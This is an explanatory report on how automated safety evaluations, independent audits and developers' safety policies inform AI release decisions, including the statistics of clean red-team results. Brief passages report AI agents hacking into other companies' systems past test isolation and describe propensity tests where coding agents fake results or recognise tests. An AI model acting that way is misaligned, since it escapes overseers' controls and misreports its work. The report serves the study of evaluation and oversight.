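# Automated safety evaluations and independent audits as evidence for releasing AI models

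## The release decision and the two kinds of evidence

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They can point to evidence of how the model did on safety tests and evidence of whether the company's own safeguards work. On 29 September 2026, six companies made a public promise about the safeguards in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed the one-page document with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

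The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* carries most of the text. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the model from hacking into technical systems or entering them in unintended ways.
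2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external examiners, and sees that the company acts on them.

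Other industries have long had similar arrangements. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares this one with the way banks, public companies and healthcare businesses bring in outsiders so that managers are not the sole judges of their own controls. Those industries mostly work under rules, whereas the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, carries no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the four layers into law later. Some of those at the meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Amodei signed but was cautious about what came next, saying that the mechanism for addressing the risks "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,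 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Much of the discussion concerns the outside examiner. The text does not define "auditor" or "evaluator". It also has no rules on qualifications or independence, no test methods and no duty to publish what the examiner finds, as National Law Review observes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing methodology, and that the companies have agreed only to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour, and that customers and regulators would not know how much confidence to place in either. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may do the work,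 but her complaint is fair.

The word "or" in "auditor or evaluator" also matters, because the two jobs are different and require different skills. An external evaluator is usually an outside body that tests a model, while an auditor checks a company's claims or safeguards against stated criteria. The Accord's phrase "operating as intended" describes the auditor's job. A laboratory that spent a month trying to get a model to write malware would learn a good deal about the model, but not whether the company's monitoring had been running since spring.

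### Who decides, and between what

A release decision is the choice to release a model, delay it, restrict access to it or withhold it. A delay gives the company time to run more tests or repair a safeguard. A company can restrict access by, for example, offering the model only to selected customers or offering it to everyone with its riskier functions switched off. A company that withholds a model may still use it internally, so withholding does not remove every risk.

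In the United States the company decides whether to release a model, and the Accord does not change that. The board committee receives reports, but the Accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The federal government has a limited role. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. Three months later the framework was still not public, and a coalition of advocates urged the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). State and EU laws add other duties.

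The developer that decides whether to release a model also earns money from releasing it. According to National Law Review, a company may have enormous financial reasons to deploy quickly even when its tests have turned up unresolved risks. Several developers have tried to constrain their own decisions in advance by publishing safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include commitments to stop deploying a model if a capability of concern appears before the matching safeguards are in place, and to halt development on a similar condition. The policies also give timelines for testing, which may cover training and the periods before and after deployment, and state an intention to avoid underestimating the model's capabilities. Testers do this through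 elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the most the model can do.

Under a commitment of this sort, the company will not deploy a model that can do X until safeguard Y is in place. Tests on the model provide evidence about whether it can do X, but they only partly cover whether Y is in place and works. Testers can directly probe safeguards that are part of the model's behaviour, such as trained refusals of certain requests. Other safeguards depend on people following procedures, such as reading monitoring alerts or signing a form before launch, and prompting the model can't show whether they did.

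### Testing a model

An automated safety evaluation is a set of tests that software runs on a model and scores. The tester then compares the result with a threshold the company set beforehand. People still choose the tests, write the scoring rules and set the threshold.

In a post on third-party testing, OpenAI says that earlier evaluations treated the model as a chatbot. The model answered a prompt written like a user's question, and an evaluator judged the answer. In the automated version, a program judges the answer. For example, the program might count how often the model complies with requests for help with a cyberattack, and the company might have decided in advance not to release the model if it complies above a certain rate.

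Newer models can use tools, keep track of information over many steps and act inside a larger workflow. A model set up this way is called an agent. A single answer is little evidence of what an agent can do, so testers have to give it a task and somewhere to carry it out. A cyber evaluation might put the agent in a simulated computer network and use software to check at the end whether it has obtained a protected file. The score depends on the model, the tools it had, how long it was allowed to run and how hard the testers worked to draw out its abilities, so the result applies to one version of a model in one set-up.

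### Controls, and whether they work

A control is a procedure or technical safeguard that a company uses to prevent or detect harm. Examples include monitoring agents, requiring a named person to sign off before a release, and isolating a test environment so that an agent practising attacks can't reach real computers.

That last control matters in practice. According to Hindustan Times, which cites Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems. An examiner would want to know whether the planned isolation was too weak, so that a capable agent could get through even when staff had set everything up correctly, or whether the plan was sound but someone left a connection open when carrying it out.

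Auditors distinguish between a control's design effectiveness and its operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its purpose if people carried it out as described. For the isolation at OpenAI, the examiner would read the specification and ask whether a boundary built to it would hold against the agents that OpenAI now tests. Operating effectiveness is whether people carried out the control as described throughout a period. At Anthropic, for example, the examiner would look for evidence that the boundary was in place on each test run of the past six months, or on a sample of them. A control can fail either check while passing the other. For example, a filter can run every day as described but be badly designed. This possibility deserves more attention in fast-moving AI companies than it gets in ordinary auditing, because a boundary that was adequate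 for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's, even if nobody has changed it.

In an independent audit, an outside party examines a company's claims or controls against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. This definition excludes a company's review of itself, a consultant's general impressions, which lack criteria, and a private conversation with the chief executive, which produces no report. How much confidence the conclusion deserves, which auditors call the level of assurance, depends on the access the auditors had and the work they did. For an AI company, the criteria could come from its own safety policy. If Google's policy, for example, required a certain evaluation before every major release, an auditor could list the releases in the period, ask for the record of each evaluation and report any that was missing or late.

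The word "audit" is used in more than one sense. *Frontier AI auditing*, a paper that argues for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, describes an audit as combining verification, which confirms whether a claim is accurate, with evaluation, which analyses systems and organisational practices. This is broader than an accountant's examination of controls because it can also cover the model. In either sense, an outside laboratory that only runs tests and reports the scores has not performed an audit.

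### Who examines, and what they examine

Who does the examining is a separate question from what they examine. Either a company or an outsider can run automated tests or audit safeguards, and all four combinations occur or are at least promised. Public discussion often conflates the two questions by contrasting "automated testing by the company" with "independent auditing of safeguards", as if the examiner determined the kind of examination.

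| | The model's behaviour | The organisation's controls |
|---|---|---|
| The developer examines | OpenAI tests its own model before release | Meta's internal team checks that monitoring works, as the Accord provides |
| An outsider examines | Experts whom OpenAI invites test its models | An auditor checks Anthropic's controls, as the Accord provides |

Developers still do much of the testing of their own models, which, as Business Standard notes, puts them in the awkward position of being both creator and chief assessor. Bringing in outside testers helps with this problem, but they still study the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. These assessments may catch what the company's own staff missed. By contrast,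 the internal team in the Accord consists of company employees who examine whether the company's controls work.

Some work fits more than one of the table's columns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two ways an outsider might check a safety claim. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the claim with different methods from the developer's to see whether it still holds. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the conclusions follow, and may rerun some of the tests. The reruns test the model, while the rest of the review examines how the company works and is close to an audit if it follows stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion.

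Auditors can use software too, so its use does not distinguish audits from evaluations either. An outside evaluator can run the same automated tests as the developer, and an auditor can use a program to search every sign-off record from the past year, when a person would have had time for only forty. The two kinds of work can also be offered together. Desai describes one such package from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination, a standard type of audit of a service company's controls, with technical tests of agents that the assessors repeat every quarter.

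An evaluation can also be a control, meaning a procedure meant to prevent harm. If a company requires every model to pass a cyber evaluation before release, an auditor can check whether staff ran the evaluation before the launch, on the version the company launched, and against the threshold fixed beforehand. The score is evidence about the model, and the record of when and how staff obtained it adds evidence about the company. Readers of the score will want that record too, because a good result on the wrong version is very weak evidence about the released model.

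An automated evaluation measures how a model behaved under particular tests, while an audit of controls over time checks whether those controls worked during a given period. The two kinds of evidence can therefore conflict even when both are accurate. A model may pass every test during a month when the company's monitoring was down, or a company may keep all its controls running around a model whose most dangerous ability nobody thought to test.

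## How an automated evaluation reaches a pass or a fail

Software scores an automated evaluation, but people make most of the choices that determine the score. The Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI ran on its o3 model, shows where people make those choices. The test comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and requires a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, which is help that someone growing a dangerous virus might need. In its report on o3's safety tests, published on 16 April 2025, OpenAI said that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1.

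### Choosing the risk and the questions

The first step is to decide which capabilities, such as skill in virology, to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A capability qualifies only if it offers a plausible and measurable route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would handle it through other policies. A model could therefore pass every test under the framework and still be very good at producing propaganda.

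For each area, OpenAI then describes in words the level of capability it considers too high. In biology, a model reaches the level called High if it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background. Software can't measure that directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies, and its staff have to judge how good each proxy is. For example, a model that is excellent at troubleshooting experiments on paper may be of little use to a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory.

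The format of the questions also affects the result. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and o1 both scored 59%. Anyone who relied on that result would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor. SecureBio's recommended version, which it published after the o3 report, is harder because the model must pick out every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that the choice of format changed the finding. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The tie may have meant only that the easier version could no longer distinguish between strong models.

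### Running the model

The tester also has to choose which version of the model to run and which safeguards to leave on. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a virology question would count as a wrong answer, so a model that knew the answer could still score low and appear safe. OpenAI therefore runs its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, which may mean building a separate variant. Staff must then decide whether that variant is similar enough to the product for the result to apply to it.

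Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so testers decide when to stop based on time and money. OpenAI aims to match what a determined attacker could get from the model, so it uses the model's most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work into steps). If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, testers may also train it further on the dangerous task, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use.

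According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a dangerous level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts it expects from adversaries, because specific methods went out of date. The new requirement is probably better science, but an outsider can check a 1% figure far more easily than a judgement about adversaries.

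The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how they are counted. Language models give different answers to the same question on different runs, so testers usually run each item several times. Suppose an agent breaks into a simulated network in 20% of its attempts. Its average score is 20%, but if the tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success as a pass, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures are accurate, and a company could reasonably report either, but the 89% is closer to the real danger if failed attacks go unnoticed.

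### Grading the answers and setting the bar

Software can grade a multiple-choice question by matching letters, and it can grade some agent tasks by checking whether a protected file has been copied. Written answers are harder to grade, so companies often give them to another language model with a marking guide, and that model makes mistakes too.

Chao, Debenedetti, Robey and colleagues measured such mistakes in *JailbreakBench* (2024). They compared the verdicts of six automated graders on 300 exchanges with the majority label from human experts, who had marked each exchange as harmful or not. GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 90% of the time, missing 9% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard, a model Meta built to detect unsafe text, missed 61% of the harmful answers. Today's graders are probably better. The sample also included harmless exchanges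 chosen to resemble harmful ones, which raises the rate of false alarms.

Even a 10% error rate can obscure what a tester wants to measure. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests and another to 5%, a grader with GPT-4's error rates from that study would report about 10.8% and 14.0%, so false alarms would hide most of the fivefold difference. Staff can read the flagged answers and remove the mistakes, but they seldom have time to read all the unflagged ones, which include the harmful answers the grader missed.

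The tester then combines the items into a result. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to release. A model that scores 90% on four stages and 10% on the fifth averages 74%. Only someone who understands the fifth stage can tell whether the weakness would stop an attacker or whether the attacker could find the missing information in a textbook.

Finally, someone decides what score is too high. Human experts' scores are a common standard of comparison, but developers do not always provide them. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have equalled them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder format of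 the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Still, most people would make quite different decisions about a model described as somewhat better than the last Gemini and one described as about as good as an expert.

### Three kinds of test, three kinds of pass

The meaning of a pass depends on what the evaluation measures. The virology test measures what a model can do. Other evaluations measure what it tends to do (its propensities) or whether the safeguards around it work.

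| What the test measures | What the tester runs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available | The tester could not bring the model up to the dangerous level |
| Propensity | The version meant for release, in realistic situations | The model did the unwanted thing rarely or never in those situations |
| Safeguards | The model with its protections on, under attack | Attackers got through less often, or with more difficulty, than the limit allows |

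A propensity test might give a coding agent a task it cannot finish honestly and count how often it fakes the result. The test does not measure whether the agent could fake results well if it tried. A pass is also good evidence only if the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, which becomes doubtful if it recognises the test.

OpenAI's framework requires staff to list the ways severe harm could occur, match each to a safeguard, and set a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for that safeguard. A safeguard might be the model's refusals, monitoring that catches abusive users in time, or limits on who gets access. Each needs its own test. For example, a thousand failed attempts to trick the model into answering are evidence about its refusals, but not about whether the monitoring team would have noticed the attempts.

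A model's refusal to explain how to culture a virus is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test the tester learns nothing from it. If a summary reports "passed safety testing" without naming the kind of test, readers may miss this difference. A company may release a model that failed its capability test if the model's safeguards passed theirs, and OpenAI's framework allows this for models at the High level.

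### Errors in the tests themselves

Everything so far assumes that the questions and answer keys are right. Two audits found many that were wrong in well-known benchmarks, one for programming and one for mathematics, though both benchmarks test capability rather than safety.

SWE-bench Verified tests a model on real software problems by running test cases on its code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so these flaws affect at least 16% of all its problems. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which can inflate their scores. In June 2026, the research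 institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*) that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

In a programming benchmark, a test case that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which is mostly a nuisance for the company selling it. In a test of dangerous capability, the same flaw would make the model more likely to pass. These audits show that heavily used, expert-written tests can contain errors for a long time, though they don't show that safety tests contain as many. Many safety tests also get less outside scrutiny, because developers keep the questions private so that they don't leak into training data or help an attacker. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, for example, covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but didn't show any of them.

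Outsiders can find the errors in such a test only if the company discloses enough about it. Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partially by at least one test in the three reports, and eight were met in full. Individual tests met far fewer. The best test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23.

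No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The last omission is serious because it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the company set the threshold before or after seeing the score. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading the companies against their own standard. However, they had chosen companies that were already among the most open.

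Reports have since grown much longer, but not always clearer. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is 217 pages long. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi complained that he often found scores with no way to tell what they meant, and quoted the statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

### What automation does well

The case for automated tests is that, once a test exists, a company can run thousands of items overnight, under the same conditions, on every new version of a model. Human experts cannot do that, and two experts may mark the same answer differently. OpenAI says it uses what it calls "scalable evaluations" because of its faster release schedule. It backs them with periodic deeper studies that check whether the automated results can be trusted.

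Automated evaluations may be most valuable for comparing versions of a model. A flawed answer key does less damage when the new and old models are tested on the same items, because the same flaws affect both scores. The o3 virology result shows a limit of this method, since a test that is too easy will show no change even when there has been one.

Testers can also run automated tests on partly trained models and catch a dangerous ability months before release, when the company can still change the training. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to check behaviour and safeguards, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Anthropic, however, found that it was testing too often. It used to repeat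 its full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model, but teams were rushing from one round to the next instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods, so it extended the interval to six months.

### What a company must do after a fail

The effect of an automated score depends on the developer's own policy. In the December 2025 edition of its comparison of these policies, METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the twelve developers it studied. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people review the automated score before the company decides whether to release the model.

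OpenAI comes closest to using a numerical trigger. Before deployment, each model that its framework covers goes through the automated tests, each of which has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need further action. It can also decide that the model has reached a dangerous level, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

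A finding of High means that OpenAI will not deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the next level, Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

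How much this binds OpenAI depends on what "sufficiently" means. A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards do not specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right. An automated test can measure how often a filter fails, but the framework lets the people who want to launch decide what failure rate is acceptable.

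In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. The evidence did not establish that Astra had reached it, but the possibility led OpenAI to pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and to plan for government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

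OpenAI said the same month that it was rewriting the framework, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published. OpenAI's practice has changed since then. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post by OpenAI, describes evaluating models and safeguards during research, before internal use and before public release, and requiring a safety review before each move to the next stage.

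Anthropic's policy once relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 it began to require an argument that the model was far enough from the dangerous level, on the grounds that fixed tests could miss new risks or set off false alarms. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet give much advance detail about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy describes the thresholds in words. For automated AI research, for example, Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress. Test scores go into a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next.

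The larger change came with version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed publicly not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace.

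Anthropic still commits to delays in some cases, but only for models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay if a model can help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, but it does promise to maintain its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests and rewards for people who find ways around them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

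*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously welcomed the rewrite. GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, and valued the new reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. After a failed evaluation, Anthropic now has to explain itself more often than it has to stop.

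Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated to version 3.1 in April 2026, sits between the two. It sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning evaluations, followed by a wider assessment of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger proportionate assessment and protection before a model reaches a critical level. An early warning therefore leads to more study and some added protection, and the decision about release comes later. According to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a documented safety case,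 a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before broad deployment.

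## What a clean test result proves

A model can pass an automated evaluation even if it fails on some prompts, as long as the failures stay below the threshold. The simplest pass to analyse is a clean result, in which the testers saw no failures. Suppose a company sends its model 520 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. The model may still comply with the next one, but the result makes high failure rates implausible. A short calculation gives the highest rate that remains plausible.

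### The highest plausible failure rate

Medical researchers have faced this problem too. In the 1990s, surgeons reported series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died, and some recommended the operations on that basis. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, responded with a formula that James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand had published in 1983. In the series they examined, no patient had lost a limb or died because of a major blood-vessel injury. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or even 12%.

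The formula works the same way for an AI model. Let p be the chance that the model fails on one prompt, so that its chance of passing is 1 − p. If the n prompts are independent trials, meaning that the result on one does not affect the chances on another, the model passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. The 95% bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

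(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

With 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests called AdvBench, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%, or about one failure in 174. With 2,100 prompts, it is 0.14%, or one in 701. If users sent a million similar requests to a model that passed the 520-prompt test, it could give about 5,700 harmful answers without contradicting the clean result.

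The bound is usually well above the best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had such a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk, while the raw fraction is zero. Neither number is a sensible basis for choosing between the agents. The paper instead starts with a prior, which describes what someone believed before seeing the data. Its example prior had an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk fell to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that it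 was below 0.11%.

This method's weakness is that its answer depends heavily on the prior when there are no failures. Winkler and colleagues found that even priors meant to be neutral gave very different results. A company that has measured the failure rates of five similar models has some basis for a prior about a sixth, but much less if the sixth has abilities that the others lacked.

Treating the upper bound as an estimate can also give false reassurance. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had so far produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. Using the upper bound as the test's false alarm rate would have put her chance of having the disorder at about 2%. The family's best estimate of that rate gave about 5%, so the upper bound understated the danger. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it took the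 upper bound of 0.57% as the failure rate of an old model with a clean result, and then said a new model with two failures in 520 (0.38%) was safer.

### How far a pass should change the odds

Someone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much a pass should change their mind. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a pass if the model is unsafe by the probability of a pass if it is safe. Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

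To calculate it, someone has to say what "unsafe" and "safe" mean. Suppose an unsafe model fails at rate p and an acceptable one fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, it comes out as follows.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that the unsafe model gets a clean result | Chance that the acceptable model does | Likelihood ratio |
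|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 |

If a company initially put the probability that its model was unsafe at 50%, a clean result would lower it to about 7% in the first row, 44% in the second and 49% in the third. The rows differ only in how rare the harm is. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a run with no failures would be surprising. A model that fails 0.01% of the time would probably pass all 520 prompts, and so would a better model, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart.

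The similarity between the two models being compared weakens the ratios for common harms, but not much for rare ones. If the unsafe model is instead compared with a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio is the unsafe model's chance of a clean result, which is in the second column. For a harm with a rate of 0.01%, that is still 0.95.

### Kaur's boundary

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses this ratio to work out which safety claims a test of a given size can support. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its failures.) The paper is a July 2026 preprint by a single author, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur does not claim that the mathematics is new, and the formula above reproduces the paper's main figures. The table shows how many independent prompts a model must pass, with no failures, to cut the odds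 that it is unsafe by a given factor.

| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Odds cut by half | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires a test about ten times larger. Kaur's boundary is the failure rate below which even the largest feasible test is too small. If N is the largest number of independent prompts a developer can run, and the aim is only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.39/N. For 100,000 prompts, the boundary is 0.0014%, or one failure in about 72,000 prompts. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. How far the odds need to fall depends on how serious a mistaken release would be.

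The figure of 100,000 is an assumption. Software can send a model a million prompts, but writing a million independent ones is much harder, so the boundary is a rough guide to scale rather than a fixed limit. Kaur also doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below it, because nobody has measured those rates well.

Kaur then checked eight test suites against these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. None is large enough to reliably detect much rarer failures. Even on the largest, with 2,100 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would get a clean result in 12% of runs, and one that fails 0.01% of the time would get one in 81%.

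The suites are worse at comparing models, because chance affects both scores. Suppose a new model fails 0.5% of the time and the old one failed 1% of the time. AdvBench would detect the improvement in about 23% of comparisons, and the largest suite in 59%. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the failure rates, so the review assesses the suites' size, not their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest contributes 250 harmless prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest suite, a version of SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would not be evidence that a model refuses harmful requests.

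### When one failure outweighs a clean result

The same method can weigh a run with exactly one failure. An unsafe model is twice as likely as an acceptable one to fail on any given prompt, but the other 519 passes still count in the model's favour. The likelihood ratio is therefore

2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.13%. The clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 0.71, and the failure multiplies them by about 1.41. For rarer harms, a failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. At a rate of 0.01%, a failure multiplies the odds by 1.95, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.97.

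For more common harms, the clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur's abstract describes it as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". That phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the two results point in opposite directions. Above a rate of about 0.27%, both are evidence for the safer model, because an unsafe one would probably have failed more than once in 520 prompts. At 1%, one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe about sevenfold, and a clean result cuts them about fourteenfold.

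### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent and drawn at random from a larger population. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A clean result establishes accuracy on the fixed set for the answers the testers saw. The 95% bound applies to the wider population, which may itself differ from what users ask after release.

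Test writers often produce many prompts from one template by changing a few words each time. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The correlation is 0 if those results are unrelated and 1 if the prompts always pass or fail together. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent trials.

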